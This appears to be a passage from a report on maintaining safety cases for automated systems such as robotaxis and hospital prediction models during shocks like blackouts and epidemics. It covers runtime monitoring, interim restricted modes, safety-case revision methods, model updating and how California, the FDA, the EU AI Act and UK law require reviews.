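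The normal rate also changes with the season and the day of the week. The hospital can allow for this by basing its thresholds on how much the daily rate varied in past years, instead of relying on the formula alone.

### From an alarm to a level of confidence

Most monitors give a yes-or-no answer. Two methods from 2026 use operating data to update a numerical level of confidence in a claim. Both use subjective logic, which divides opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After r successes and s failures, the values are

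belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

They always add up to 1, and uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) applies such updates to a detector for traffic cones at roadworks. In tests, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956. In operation, a monitor examines ten video frames at a time and counts a frame as a failure if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. Three failures in ten frames give a belief of 0.58, a disbelief of 0.25 and an uncertainty of 0.17.

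Adding those ten results to the test record would lower the success rate only from 95.7% to 95.6%, so a long good record would hide a sudden failure, as it does in Popov's method. Herd and Heinemann therefore add a penalty. After combining the old and new evidence, they move some of the belief to disbelief in proportion to the failures. In their simulations, confidence dropped as soon as failures appeared and recovered slowly afterwards.

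The penalty makes the method respond quickly, but it is a design choice and not a consequence of probability theory, so a belief of 0.8 after several penalties does not mean an 80% chance that the claim is true. The method also assumes that each group of frames is independent of the next, although neighbouring frames usually show the same cones. The simulator recorded where every cone was, information a car on a real road would not have.

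CUBICS, the method that showed how poorly a detector found people in fog, keeps a separate estimate of the detector's performance for each driving condition. When the vehicle's software is unsure which condition applies, and gives an 80% chance to one and 20% to another, Herd and colleagues count a failure as 0.8 of a failure in the first and 0.2 in the second. The method also accounts for very small samples. Their data included only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. A simple average would give a detection rate of 0%, but CUBICS estimates 33%, with an uncertainty of 0.67.

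CUBICS gives old and new evidence equal weight, so it reacts slowly to a sudden change. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest gradually discounting old data in future versions. Without that change, CUBICS is better suited to identifying which conditions have too little evidence before a shock occurs than to detecting the shock itself.

Herd and Heinemann suggest acting on a drop in confidence only after it has lasted for a minimum period, which would prevent constant switching back and forth. A hospital may reasonably wait a day for confirmation, but a robotaxi company can wait only minutes, because in the blackout robotaxis were blocking emergency crews within an hour of the surge in requests.

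### Assumptions that nobody noticed

With all these methods, people can monitor only what they have thought of. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had not anticipated or had forgotten they were making. A hospital that never wrote down its dependence on the mobile network will not have a monitor for it. CUBICS likewise cannot estimate performance in conditions that nobody defined.

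Looking for challenges to each claim will uncover some of these assumptions, and the tests on inputs and outputs can detect changes that nobody predicted. Ratiu and colleagues also propose a meta-SPI to flag harm that occurs when no lower-level indicator has crossed its threshold. It reveals a missing indicator, but only after someone may have been hurt.

Signals from outside the organisation work better for sudden shocks. A declared emergency, a power company's outage map or an order closing the schools can serve as a signpost for many assumptions at once, including unwritten ones. The World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020, weeks before Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alarm. A rule that any declared epidemic prompts a review of every prediction model would have started a review, even if nobody had foreseen that a virus would disrupt that particular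 model.

These signals can cause false alarms. A company that reviewed its robotaxi service whenever a few traffic lights went dark would have done so during the earlier, smaller outages that Waymo's vehicles handled well. A higher threshold would mean fewer false alarms but less warning. Outside information can also be wrong, as the power company's repair estimates were on the day of the blackout.

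A shock may also disable the monitoring, as happened at Facebook when its reviewers went home. In a hospital, the same power cut may stop an early-warning tool and freeze the dashboard used to monitor it. Missing data should therefore trigger an alarm too, ideally on a device with its own battery.

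## Restricting the system and revising its safety case

When a monitor shows that an assumption has failed, someone has to decide what the system may do for the next few hours. Rewriting the safety case takes much longer, so they have to decide without a revised one. They can let the system continue with a warning, narrow its permitted use, fall back to a simpler method, or switch it off.

### The first hours

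Suppose an epidemic fills the invented hospital that uses the early-warning tool. During one shift, ten of its 300 ward patients are getting dangerously worse. The tool flags 30 patients, including eight of those ten, but the two outreach nurses have time for only 15 visits. Each response gives the nurses a different way to choose whom to visit.

| Response | How the nurses choose 15 patients | How many of the ten they find |
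|---|---|---|
| Continue with a warning | In the order the flags arrive | 4 on average |
| Narrow the use | The hospital raises the threshold, so the tool flags only the 15 patients at highest risk | 6 |
| Use a simpler method | Ward nurses add up a risk score on paper | 5 |
| Switch off | The outreach nurses use their own judgement on rounds | 3 |

A warning helps only if the people who receive it can act on it. A nurse who has time can check a doubtful flag by examining the patient, but not when there are twice as many flags as visits. Warning a robotaxi's passengers does not help an ambulance stuck behind it.

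Narrowing the tool's use is safer if the hospital can identify where its evidence still holds and use the tool only there. Raising the threshold works here because the tool still ranks patients well, as most of the hospital models did during COVID-19. If the new disease had made the ranking useless, the 15 flagged patients would be a random draw from the 300 and include only 0.5 of the ten on average. A robotaxi company can keep its vehicles out of a district without power if it knows where the outage is and the vehicles already there can leave.

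A simpler method must not depend on the assumption that failed. The paper score uses the same pulse and oxygen readings as the tool, so it will also miss patients if nurses are taking readings less often. The ward nurses also need to remember how to calculate it.

Switching the system off is the safest choice if it does more harm than good and people can manage without it. It is the worst choice in the table, but it would be better than using the tool if the tool's ranking were useless.

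In the first hours, the hospital may not know whether the ranking still holds. Raising the threshold finds six patients if the ranking holds and 0.5 if it doesn't, while the paper score finds five either way. If p is the chance that the ranking holds, raising the threshold finds more patients on average only when 6p + 0.5(1 − p) > 5, or when p is above about 82%. A hospital less confident than that should use the paper score until doctors have reviewed some cases.

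### Switching off needs a safety argument

Switching the tool off needs more justification once staff have come to rely on it, though people often treat it as the cautious option that needs none. They may be right in the first week of a trial. After two years, managers may have shortened the nurses' rounds because the tool seemed to make them less necessary, and some nurses will never have worked without it. Outreach nurses who now find three of the ten patients on their own might have found five before the tool arrived.

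The safety argument for switching off should therefore include a claim that someone has taken over each task the tool performed and has the time and equipment to do it, and another that everyone who relied on the tool knows it is off. They can easily miss this, because an alarm that is off looks the same as one that has found nothing. For Michigan's paused sepsis alarm, a complete argument would have had to cover what replaced the automatic warning.

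Some systems also have to reach a safe state before they can stop, as Waymo's vehicles had to in the San Francisco blackout.

### Revising the argument step by step

The early-warning tool's safety case, reduced to its main elements, is:

- Goal G1: Ward patients are at least as safe with the tool as without it.
- Assumption A1, attached to G1: Patients resemble those in the test records.
- Goal G2, below G1: The tool flags at least 80% of the patients who go on to need intensive care.
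- Solution Sn1, below G2: Test on 40,000 past admissions.
- Goal G3, below G1: An outreach nurse sees each flagged patient within 30 minutes.
- Assumption A2, attached to G3: The tool flags no more than 15 patients a shift.
- Solution Sn2, below G3: Response times from a six-month trial.
- Goal G4, below G1: If the tool stops, ward staff notice and return to paper charts.
- Solution Sn3, below G4: Reports of two practice shutdowns.

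In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid describe a method for revising an argument like this. Engineers begin with a damage phase, in which they find out which parts of the argument a change has undermined, and then repair those parts in a recovery phase.

The engineer first marks the failed assumptions with a cross. Here, A1 has failed because patients with a new disease fill a third of the beds, and A2 has failed because the tool flags 30 patients a shift. Some failures are harder to recognise. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a train driver who hears a warning buzzer so often that cancelling it becomes automatic. The buzzer still works, but the safety case's assumption that drivers would respond to it no longer holds.

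Next, the engineer traces every claim that depends on the failed assumptions. Failed evidence casts doubt on the claims it supports. A failed assumption casts doubt on its goal, the claims that goal supports, and everything below the goal, which inherits the assumption. A2 therefore affects G3, its evidence and G1, while A1 affects the entire argument.

This tracing deliberately includes everything the change could affect, and the engineer then decides what it actually affects. G4 probably still holds without A1, since noticing that the tool has stopped doesn't depend on which disease the patients have. But the practice shutdowns took place on fully staffed wards, so the engineer also has to check how many nurses are at work. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reason whenever an engineer decides that a claim is unaffected, because otherwise a later reader can't tell whether someone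 checked the claim or forgot about it.

The old evidence may still support a narrower claim. The hospital can rerun the test using only past emergency admissions, who are more like the uninfected patients now on the wards. If the tool still finds about 80% of those who needed intensive care, Sn1 supports a claim about uninfected patients. The trial log supports G3 up to the largest number of flags nurses handled in the trial, but not at 30 a shift.

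The hospital can count flags and time the nurses' responses on the same day. New evidence for G2 takes longer to collect. If the tool flags 40 of 50 patients who get seriously worse, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. The hospital also has to count patients who got worse on the ward because intensive care was full, or it will measure the wrong thing.

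Kelly and McDermid suggest that engineers consider repairing the argument by weakening a claim, restricting its context or finding more evidence. The hospital might use the tool only on wards for uninfected patients and raise the threshold until there are at most 15 flags a shift. This repairs G3 but damages G2, because the tool misses more patients at a higher threshold. If the hospital lowers the figure in G2 to 60%, G1 needs another supporting claim, such as "Ward nurses check every patient at least every two hours." That claim depends on staffing, so the engineer has to trace the effects again.

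Someone who did not write the revision should then review it, ideally with a nurse from the night shift. The reviewer should check the new claims and any decisions that old claims were unaffected.

Finally, the revised case should expire after a fixed period, such as 14 days, so that a temporary arrangement doesn't become permanent. It should also state that the hospital will use the paper charts if nobody renews it, because returning automatically to the normal settings would be dangerous if the epidemic were still going on. The hospital needs evidence that A1 holds again before it returns to normal use.

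A safety case can be easier to repair if its claims have a margin and more than one kind of evidence. In Kelly and McDermid's example, a nuclear reactor's trip system must respond within 5 seconds. Engineers calculated a worst case of 2.7 seconds and measured one of 2.4 seconds in tests, then found a flaw in the software used for the calculation. The tests still supported the claim, with a margin of 2.6 seconds. But margins and varied evidence give less protection against a shock, because different kinds of evidence may depend on the same assumption. For example, the hospital's test and its trial used different methods, but both took place before the epidemic.

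### Methods for finding what a change affects

Engineers still revise safety cases mostly by hand. *Safety Case Maintenance*, by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, reviews 26 automated or partly automated approaches published from 2000 to 2020. It finds that they tend to mark more of the safety case as affected by a change than actually is. It also lists the kinds of change each approach handles, such as a new requirement or a different system design. A shock is a change in the operating environment, and none of the 26 approaches is listed as handling that kind of change.

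Dynamic safety cases come closest to filling this gap. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed them in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), using an example from aviation. In *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, Habli describes a cycle of four activities: identifying the sources of doubt in the safety case, monitoring them, analysing the data and responding. The response follows rules that engineers write beforehand. In one example, if traffic density doesn't stay below an assumed limit, a rule removes every part of the argument that depends on this assumption. Another rule assigns an engineer to inspect the evidence urgently when confidence in a claim falls below a threshold.

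In the hospital, such a rule could remove G3 after a shift with more than 15 flags, which would leave G1 without full support. The document would then be accurate, but no patient would be safer until someone changed how the hospital used the tool, so the rule should also trigger one of the interim responses.

Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, contrast this approach with traditional safety cases, where having to change an argument after deployment means that it was invalid to begin with. That judgement is too harsh in a shock. An argument that assumes working traffic lights can be sound until the lights go out, and the mistake is to keep relying on it after that.

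A safety contract states a guarantee and the assumption that must be true for it to hold. In *Identifying potential deviation from required behaviour*, Muram, Javed and Punnekkat describe contracts developed at Mälardalen University in Sweden for driverless quarry trucks. One guarantees safe loading and unloading if, among other things, wireless commands take no more than 50 milliseconds and the truck responds within 100. When simulated delays broke this assumption, the trucks slowed down and allowed more time to stop. The software then updated the contract and the matching text in the safety case.

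If the safety case is rewritten automatically, it may always match what the system is doing, whether or not the system is safe. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) sensibly suggests that software handle claims with little impact and people review those with high stakes. In the hospital, software could update the count of flags, but a person should decide whether finding 60% of deteriorating patients is enough.

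Contracts can also reduce the number of claims an engineer has to check. In *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases*, Jaradat (2018) uses contracts to trace a design change to the parts of the argument it affects, and to compare thresholds set during design with operating data.

*ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) takes a broader approach, linking the safety case to the engineering models and analyses it relies on so that software can find the claims affected when a model or analysis changes. The prototype can also re-evaluate the case using data from the running system. This helps most when the link already exists. If nobody has linked the outreach nurses' rota to G3, the software won't identify G3 as affected when half the nurses are ill.

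Changes in how people run a service are especially easy to leave out. Exponent (2026), a consultancy that sells this kind of work, recommends that developers of automated vehicles write a "concept of operations" alongside the operational design domain. The concept of operations describes things such as the scale of the service and what remote assistants do, and links each item to the relevant claims in the safety case. If the number of vehicles per assistant doubles, an engineer can look up which claims to check.

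Defeaters help with doubts that don't fit a numerical threshold. The Assurance 2.0 approach involves searching for defeaters systematically and, as *Assurance 2.0* (2020) explains, recording those the safety case has answered. During a revision, the engineer can enter each failed assumption as a defeater. Someone then has to refute it, reduce its effect or accept what remains as a residual risk. If a significant doubt remains after this, the top claim fails, according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025).

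This prevents a team from quietly dropping an awkward question, but the record needs enough detail for someone else to use it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 46 papers to list 16 things to record, including what would prompt the team to reconsider the doubt and what risk remains. A card for the hospital might read: "Intensive care is full, so the records understate how many patients needed it. Review when the unit has three free beds."

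The evidence that these methods work in practice is limited:

| Method | What people have tried it on |
|---|---|
| Dynamic safety cases | Examples from aviation |
| Safety contracts | Simulators of real Volvo machines |
| ACCESS | A case study of an underwater vehicle |
| Defeater Cards | Two case studies |

Parts of this work have been tried on real systems. Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat (2015), in *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, applied a maintenance process to a safety-critical system from industry. *Tool support for assurance case development* (Denney, 2022) reports that AdvoCATE, a NASA software tool for building safety cases, has helped with real projects on unmanned aircraft. But when NASA published *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), the tool's developers still hoped to add updates from operating data, and Denney and Pai described their later implementation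 of links to such data as preliminary. None of this is evidence about revising a safety case during a shock.

### Retraining during a shock

If the failed assumption concerns a model's data, one possible repair is to retrain the model. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) tested a system that updates itself. They used the records of 34,912 COVID-19 patients at 12 hospitals around New York to predict whether each patient would survive for 28 days.

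Levy and colleagues built their models on patients from March and April 2020, when 77% survived, compared with 89% over the next two years. The main model ranked the later patients by chance of survival almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.76 instead of 0.77. But its average error in the predicted chance of survival rose from 4.7 to 11.9 percentage points, and a doctor using it would often have been much too pessimistic.

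The researchers measured this error on the latest 2,000 patients, repeated the check after every 500 new ones and updated the model whenever the error exceeded 3 points. The update they preferred changes only two numbers, a and b:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The odds of death are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving, and the log-odds are their logarithm. If b is 1 and a is −0.9, everyone's predicted odds of death fall to about 41% of their old value, so a predicted risk of 30% becomes about 15%. Changing both a and b reduced the average error over the whole period to 1.6 points. Changing only a reduced it to 2.1 points, so most of the error arose because the model predicted too many deaths overall.

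Levy and colleagues calculated the models' net benefit without updates, a measure that credits correct flags and subtracts a penalty for false ones. Over a wide range of penalties, the net benefit was negative, so by this measure switching the models off and flagging nobody would have been safer than continuing to use them unchanged.

These results show that a simple correction can work well, but the amount of data matters. In the first wave, the 12 hospitals filled the 2,000-patient window in about 11 days. Over the next two years, filling it took about 55 days on average. At that slower rate, a hospital with one-twelfth as many patients would need nearly two years. The researchers also had to wait 28 days for each outcome, and found that ignoring this delay made updating look better than it would be in practice.

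A smaller hospital could correct only *a*, which needs far fewer patients. With 200 known outcomes, 22 of them deaths, it could estimate the death rate as 11%, give or take about four points. That might be enough to correct a model that is 12 points too pessimistic, but not to learn new relations between blood tests and survival.

The original models also show the risk of training on temporary conditions. They were trained on data from the first wave in New York, when deaths were unusually common, and their predictions were wrong when survival improved. The retrained models in Munich may have had the same problem. A moving window helps because old patients drop out, but a window short enough to follow a rapid change may contain too few patients.

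An updated model also needs its own safety argument. Suppose the hospital corrects its early-warning tool in the same way and keeps the 10% threshold. A patient whose predicted risk was 18% now has a predicted risk of about 8% and no longer triggers a message. The tool flags fewer patients, so the evidence for both G2 and G3 may be out of date, even though the new risk estimates are more accurate.

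The hospital can reduce the delay by having the updating procedure approved before a shock. The approval might allow changes within a fixed range, provided a doctor compares the old and new flags on 100 recent patients and signs the result. Any larger change would need a full review. Levy and colleagues recommend that a clinician or developer, ideally both, check the updates periodically, but they tested the self-updating system only on stored records. Doctors had widely used an earlier version of the survival calculator that did not update automatically.

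*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends comparing each version with the previous one and being able to revert to it. This is good practice for routine updates, but a shock may have made the previous version unsafe. The hospital should therefore also compare the new version with the paper score and be ready to return to the paper score instead.

### Restricted modes agreed in advance

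A full revision is too slow for many shocks. A blackout, for example, may be over before the review begins. Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues (2024), in *I came, I saw, I certified*, mention a safety case for tracking traffic on airport surfaces whose preliminary version was already 200 pages long.

But this objection applies only to writing the argument during the shock. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) argues that an automated vehicle should never be in service with an invalid safety argument. The only realistic way to meet that standard in a sudden shock is to have another argument ready. An organisation can define a few restricted modes, write a short safety case for each and get them approved while conditions are normal. During the shock, the person on duty only has to check that the conditions for a mode are met.

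The hospital might agree on these:

| Mode | When to use it | What the tool does | What the mode depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No more than 15 flags a shift | Messages a nurse when a patient's risk is above 10% | Sound risk estimates and two outreach nurses |
| High load | More than 15 flags a shift | Uses a higher threshold to keep flags at 15 or fewer | Sound ranking and two outreach nurses |
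| Advice only | Doctors doubt the ranking | Shows a score on request but sends no messages | Ward nurses with time to keep paper scores |
| Off | Readings are missing or wrong | Nothing | Paper charts, trained staff and extra rounds |

These modes depend on what the hospital has lost, whatever the cause. The high-load mode would work during an epidemic or a heatwave, or after a bus crash, so the hospital doesn't have to predict which will happen. This is the best answer to the complaint that pre-approved modes cover only the shocks people have imagined, but it is incomplete because a shock could remove something that every mode needs. Each additional mode also requires evidence and training, and staff choosing from ten may pick the wrong one.

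Someone on every shift needs the authority to change the system's mode. If only the medical director can do it, staff may have to wait until morning to switch to a mode that was approved months ago.

Stress scenarios can show whether the modes would still be safe under worse conditions. The hospital supposes that several assumptions fail together and checks what each mode would still need. With one outreach nurse instead of two, there is time for only seven visits a shift, so High load needs a much higher threshold. If the power fails as well, the hospital has to use paper and must work out whether the remaining ward nurses can check 300 patients. The hospital can also work backwards to find how many nurses would have to be absent before even the Off mode became unsafe. If absences reached that number last winter, it needs another plan.

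For robotaxis, the modes have to work for emergency services too. If ten fire crews call a company's hotline at the same time, and two operators spend five minutes on each call, the last crew waits 20 minutes for an answer. A test with a single call, answered immediately, would miss this delay. An exercise should therefore include simultaneous calls, blocked streets and vehicles that crews have to move themselves. It should measure the time until the street is clear, because a quick answer is of little use if the vehicle doesn't move.

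Even a successful exercise may not represent a real emergency. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* discusses a successful test of an emergency procedure for taking a dangerous AI system offline. One defeater is that people might not follow the procedure under pressure. The same doubt applies to a robotaxi company's exercise if managers know the date and lose no fares by stopping the service. Holding some exercises at night and without notice would strengthen the evidence, though agencies can't do this often.

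The number of exercises also matters, because two successes are weak evidence that a procedure is reliable. Suppose a hospital has twice practised switching off its tool, and ward staff coped both times. Even if both exercises were fully realistic, a procedure that fails 78% of the time would pass two independent tests about once in 20 attempts. Exercises are more useful for finding faults, such as a cupboard of paper charts that nobody on the night shift can unlock.

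## When the law requires a safety case to be reviewed

Even a company that has restricted modes ready may not review its safety case after a shock unless a regulator requires it to. The law can require a review when the system changes, when the conditions around it change, or after harm has occurred. Blackouts and epidemics are changes in conditions, which the rules for vehicles and medical software cover least well.

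| Rules | When the system changes | When the world changes | After harm or a dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, driverless vehicles | Seven listed changes need an updated safety case | Companies must update maps and respond to emergency geofencing | The regulator can restrict or suspend a permit |
| FDA, medical devices | Significant changes need a new submission or a plan authorised in advance | The FDA encourages monitoring | Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions |
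| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A "substantial modification" needs a new assessment | Providers must monitor performance in use | Providers must report serious incidents |
| UK, automated vehicles | Details await further regulations | Ministers can vary or suspend an authorisation | Ministers can also impose sanctions |

### California's safety case

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. A company must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can offer a commercial service in light vehicles, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also submit a description of its safety case.

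The legal definition of a safety case, in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, is close to the usual one. The argument must show that the driving system "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. The description has 14 core elements. The one on intended use may include the expected fleet size, and the one on remote operations must explain when vehicles request help and how quickly assistants respond. Another covers how the company tests its plans for handling incidents, for example in simulations or dry runs. A careful reviewer could therefore have questioned several assumptions that failed in the December blackout. According to the law firm Covington, some companies objected that all this went further than the definition in UL 4600, but the DMV rejected the objection.

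Once a company has its permit, it must apply to amend it before it can:

- change the level of automation
- use a new type of road
- raise the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour
- operate in a new area
- remove a restriction listed in the permit, such as one on bad weather
- add a make or model of vehicle
- change the days or hours of operation.

For light vehicles, the California DMV requires the application to include an updated safety case and 25,000 more test miles. By the rule of three, 25,000 miles without a harmful event rule out only rates above about 120 events per million miles. The company would also normally drive those miles with the traffic lights working.

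All seven changes are decisions by the company rather than outside events. The list also omits fleet size, so a company could triple its fleet and keep the same number of remote assistants without applying for an amendment. The company must notify the DMV of changes to its remote assistants within ten business days, but a notice does not start a review.

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* comes closer to a general duty. It explains that the DMV removed the word "completed" from an earlier draft's reference to a safety case because manufacturers must refine the safety case throughout the life of the driving system. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Second Modified Regulatory Text* (2026) had already given this explanation. The explanation may influence how officials read the rules, but it doesn't set a deadline or specify an event after which a company must produce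 a new version. The deployment rules require an updated safety case only with an application to amend the permit. Testing permits last two years, but deployment permits don't expire, so they have no renewal to prompt a review.

The rules require companies to keep up with some outside changes. A company must certify that it has a process for updating its maps as streets and infrastructure change, and it must update its software when traffic law changes. After an earthquake, it would have to correct a map that still showed a collapsed bridge, but it would not have to reconsider whether its assistants could still answer every vehicle in time.

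### Duties during an emergency

Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, using staff who know what the vehicle is doing. Those staff must be able to immobilise the vehicle, move it, or let an official move it. During the December blackout, one dispatcher's call lasted 53 minutes, more than 100 times the new limit. The limit also applies on busy days, so a company needs enough staff for its busiest hour.

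Emergency geofencing is the clearest example of a change in the world that creates an immediate duty. An emergency official sends a message that marks an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave or avoid it. The vehicles may take much longer to get out, since those leaving a large blackout still have to cross dark junctions.

Geofencing also has to be set up in advance. When an official asks to start using it, the company has 30 business days, about six weeks, to provide the necessary information, so a city that first asks on the day of an earthquake may have to rely on the telephone.

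California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the January draft of the rules, defined an emergency as "a sudden, unexpected occurrence demanding immediate action" to protect people, property or essential services. The blackout fits that definition well. The July fireworks fit less clearly because the crowd was expected, though the gridlock may have qualified once it trapped emergency vehicles.

### The power to restrict a service

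Before April 2026, the DMV's only formal sanctions were suspending or revoking a permit. When Cruise's vehicles were blocking emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV considered a suspension too drastic and persuaded the company to halve its fleet voluntarily, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

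The California DMV can now order such a cut itself. It can limit fleet size, area, road type, weather, hours and speed, and can require a person in each vehicle. It normally gives 30 days' notice, but can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard". The January draft defined this as an operating condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the service continues while officials investigate. An earthquake that made every map in the fleet wrong could arguably meet that test before anyone was hurt.

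The DMV can use this power in time only if it knows what is happening. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, it learned of stalled robotaxis only from social media and the news until recently. Companies must now report "immobilizations", including whether a vehicle blocked an emergency crew and whether several stopped at once. But the reports are quarterly, and they count only vehicles that someone has to retrieve or drive away. Under this definition, Waymo would probably have reported only about 64 of its 1,593 stoppages in the December blackout.

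The first prominent use of the new power did not involve a shock. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November 2026, after three of the company's vehicles entered a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco and another appeared to try to get past a police traffic break. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective action. The ban was still in place on 17 November, and the DMV said it would last until Waymo showed that it had fixed the problem.

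Construction zones are an ordinary part of freeway driving, so a safety case for freeways should cover them from the start. The DMV was responding to repeated failures by the vehicles, not to a change in the roads. The order shows that the DMV can act within days and restrict driving on one type of road without closing the whole service. It is little evidence of how the DMV would respond to a blackout, when it would have hours to act and might not know which vehicles had stopped.

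The Public Utilities Commission, California's other robotaxi regulator, also held its review only after the blackout. On 6 January 2026, 17 days after the power failed, one of its judges asked companies and others how the stoppages had affected police, fire and other emergency services, according to SFMTA.

### Medical devices

American rules for medical devices also focus on changes to the product. A manufacturer must generally make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is slow for a model that needs frequent updates, so since the end of 2022 federal law has allowed a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer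 can make those changes without a new submission.

Such a plan would suit a simple correction like the one for the COVID-19 survival models in New York, because the FDA could authorise the correction method and its tests before an epidemic. The FDA expects planned changes to stay within the device's intended use, so the plan could not turn a general deterioration score into a test for a new disease.

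The main weakness is that a plan allows the manufacturer to update a model but may not require it. Unless the plan also requires monitoring, the manufacturer could comply fully while the model's warnings became less and less reliable.

The FDA has encouraged monitoring but has not made it a general duty. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that makers of AI devices plan how to track performance after sale. That September, it asked the public how best to measure performance in real use and detect changes, but did not propose a new requirement.

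Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. A model whose false alarms double in an epidemic may not count as malfunctioning, because the software is working as its designers intended. Hospitals also use some prediction models that the FDA has never reviewed.

### Europe and Britain

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a review when conditions change. Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk AI system must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. If the system no longer meets them, the provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. A fall in accuracy could therefore require action even if nobody had changed the software. The Act also requires technical documentation and continuous risk management, which serve much the same purpose as a safety case, though it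 doesn't use that term.

A system needs a new conformity assessment, the formal check before sale, only after a "substantial modification", meaning a change to the system that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. An epidemic does not modify the software, so it cannot trigger a new assessment, however much it changes the patients. If a provider started offering an old tool for a new disease, the tool would probably need a new assessment because its intended purpose would be different.

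The main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but that year the EU agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. A private hospital could therefore buy a tool in 2026 and still be using it outside these rules during an epidemic in 2029, provided its design had not changed significantly.

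Cars are largely outside this part of the Act. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separately regulates vehicles in use. Ministers authorise a vehicle if it can drive itself safely and legally in the intended places and circumstances, and they can later vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The government must also monitor how authorised vehicles perform in general and publish reports.

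This gives British ministers a good legal basis for responding to a change in conditions. A vehicle that was safe on a city's streets may not be safe there after a flood, even if its software hasn't changed. But Parliament left much of the detail to later regulations, which will determine whether companies have to revise their safety cases after a shock. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

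### When regulators relax the rules

In an emergency, regulators often relax review requirements rather than order new reviews. In April 2020 the FDA said it would not object if companies sold certain digital therapies for psychiatric conditions without the usual review, as long as the therapies did not create an undue risk. It took a similar approach to limited changes to imaging systems it had already cleared, including software that analyses images of the lungs.

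There is a good case for this. Regulators normally compare a product's risks with those of ordinary care before approving it, and in spring 2020 ordinary care was often unavailable. For a patient who could no longer see a therapist, the alternative to an imperfect app might have been no treatment. Requiring the usual evidence could have kept out tools better than anything patients had left, and a review that takes months may finish after the emergency is over.

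A product may reach many people just when the evidence for it is weakest. For example, the COVID-19 blood-test models in Linz did much worse when tested on later patients than when tested on a random split of the data.

The FDA's similar experience with antibody tests, which are not software, shows how quickly such a policy can go wrong. In March 2020 it let companies sell these tests based on their own validation. Seven weeks later, with many inaccurate tests on the market, it required the companies to apply for emergency authorisation.

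Temporary permissions can also last a long time. Most of the FDA's emergency policies for devices ended only in November 2023, about six months after the public health emergency ended. Manufacturers and hospitals therefore had more than three years to come to rely on them.

The EU AI Act has an emergency exception that lets an authority allow a high-risk system into use for a limited period before its conformity assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health. A regulator could attach conditions to that kind of permission to strengthen the checks during use. For example, it could require the provider to report a few figures every day and let the permission lapse after 60 days unless the evidence supports renewing it.

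### Whether a declared emergency should require a review

Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle engineer, argues that if a company handles a blackout badly, regulators should demand some proof that it could handle an earthquake (Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). That review would follow one failure and prepare for the next shock. A general duty would go further by requiring everyone operating an approved automated system in an affected area to check the system's deployment assumptions whenever an authority declared an emergency, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

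The staff time required is a serious objection if the duty means a full revision. If a hospital has 40 prediction models and each revision takes five working days, it needs 200 days of skilled work just when it is short of staff. A short check, in which someone spends half an hour per model comparing a one-page list of assumptions with the day's figures, would take 20 hours in total, and only the models that fail it would need more work.

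A duty could also delay useful changes if it worked like California's permit amendments. The DMV has 30 business days to decide whether an application is complete and another 30 to ask for corrections, so a company could wait about 12 weeks to learn what was wrong. Operators should therefore be free to narrow a system's use first and explain afterwards. But California's list, read literally, requires an amended permit even for shorter hours, although the DMV would presumably not object if a company stopped early for one night.

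An official declaration usually has a date and an area, so vagueness is less of a problem than it may seem. But declarations are an imperfect guide to which assumptions have failed. A blackout may be over before anyone declares an emergency, and a declared drought gives a hospital no reason to check its sepsis alarm. Each safety case could also name its own triggers, such as a set number of failed traffic lights or absent nurses. The regulator would need to approve these in advance, because a company might otherwise choose triggers that it never expected to reach.

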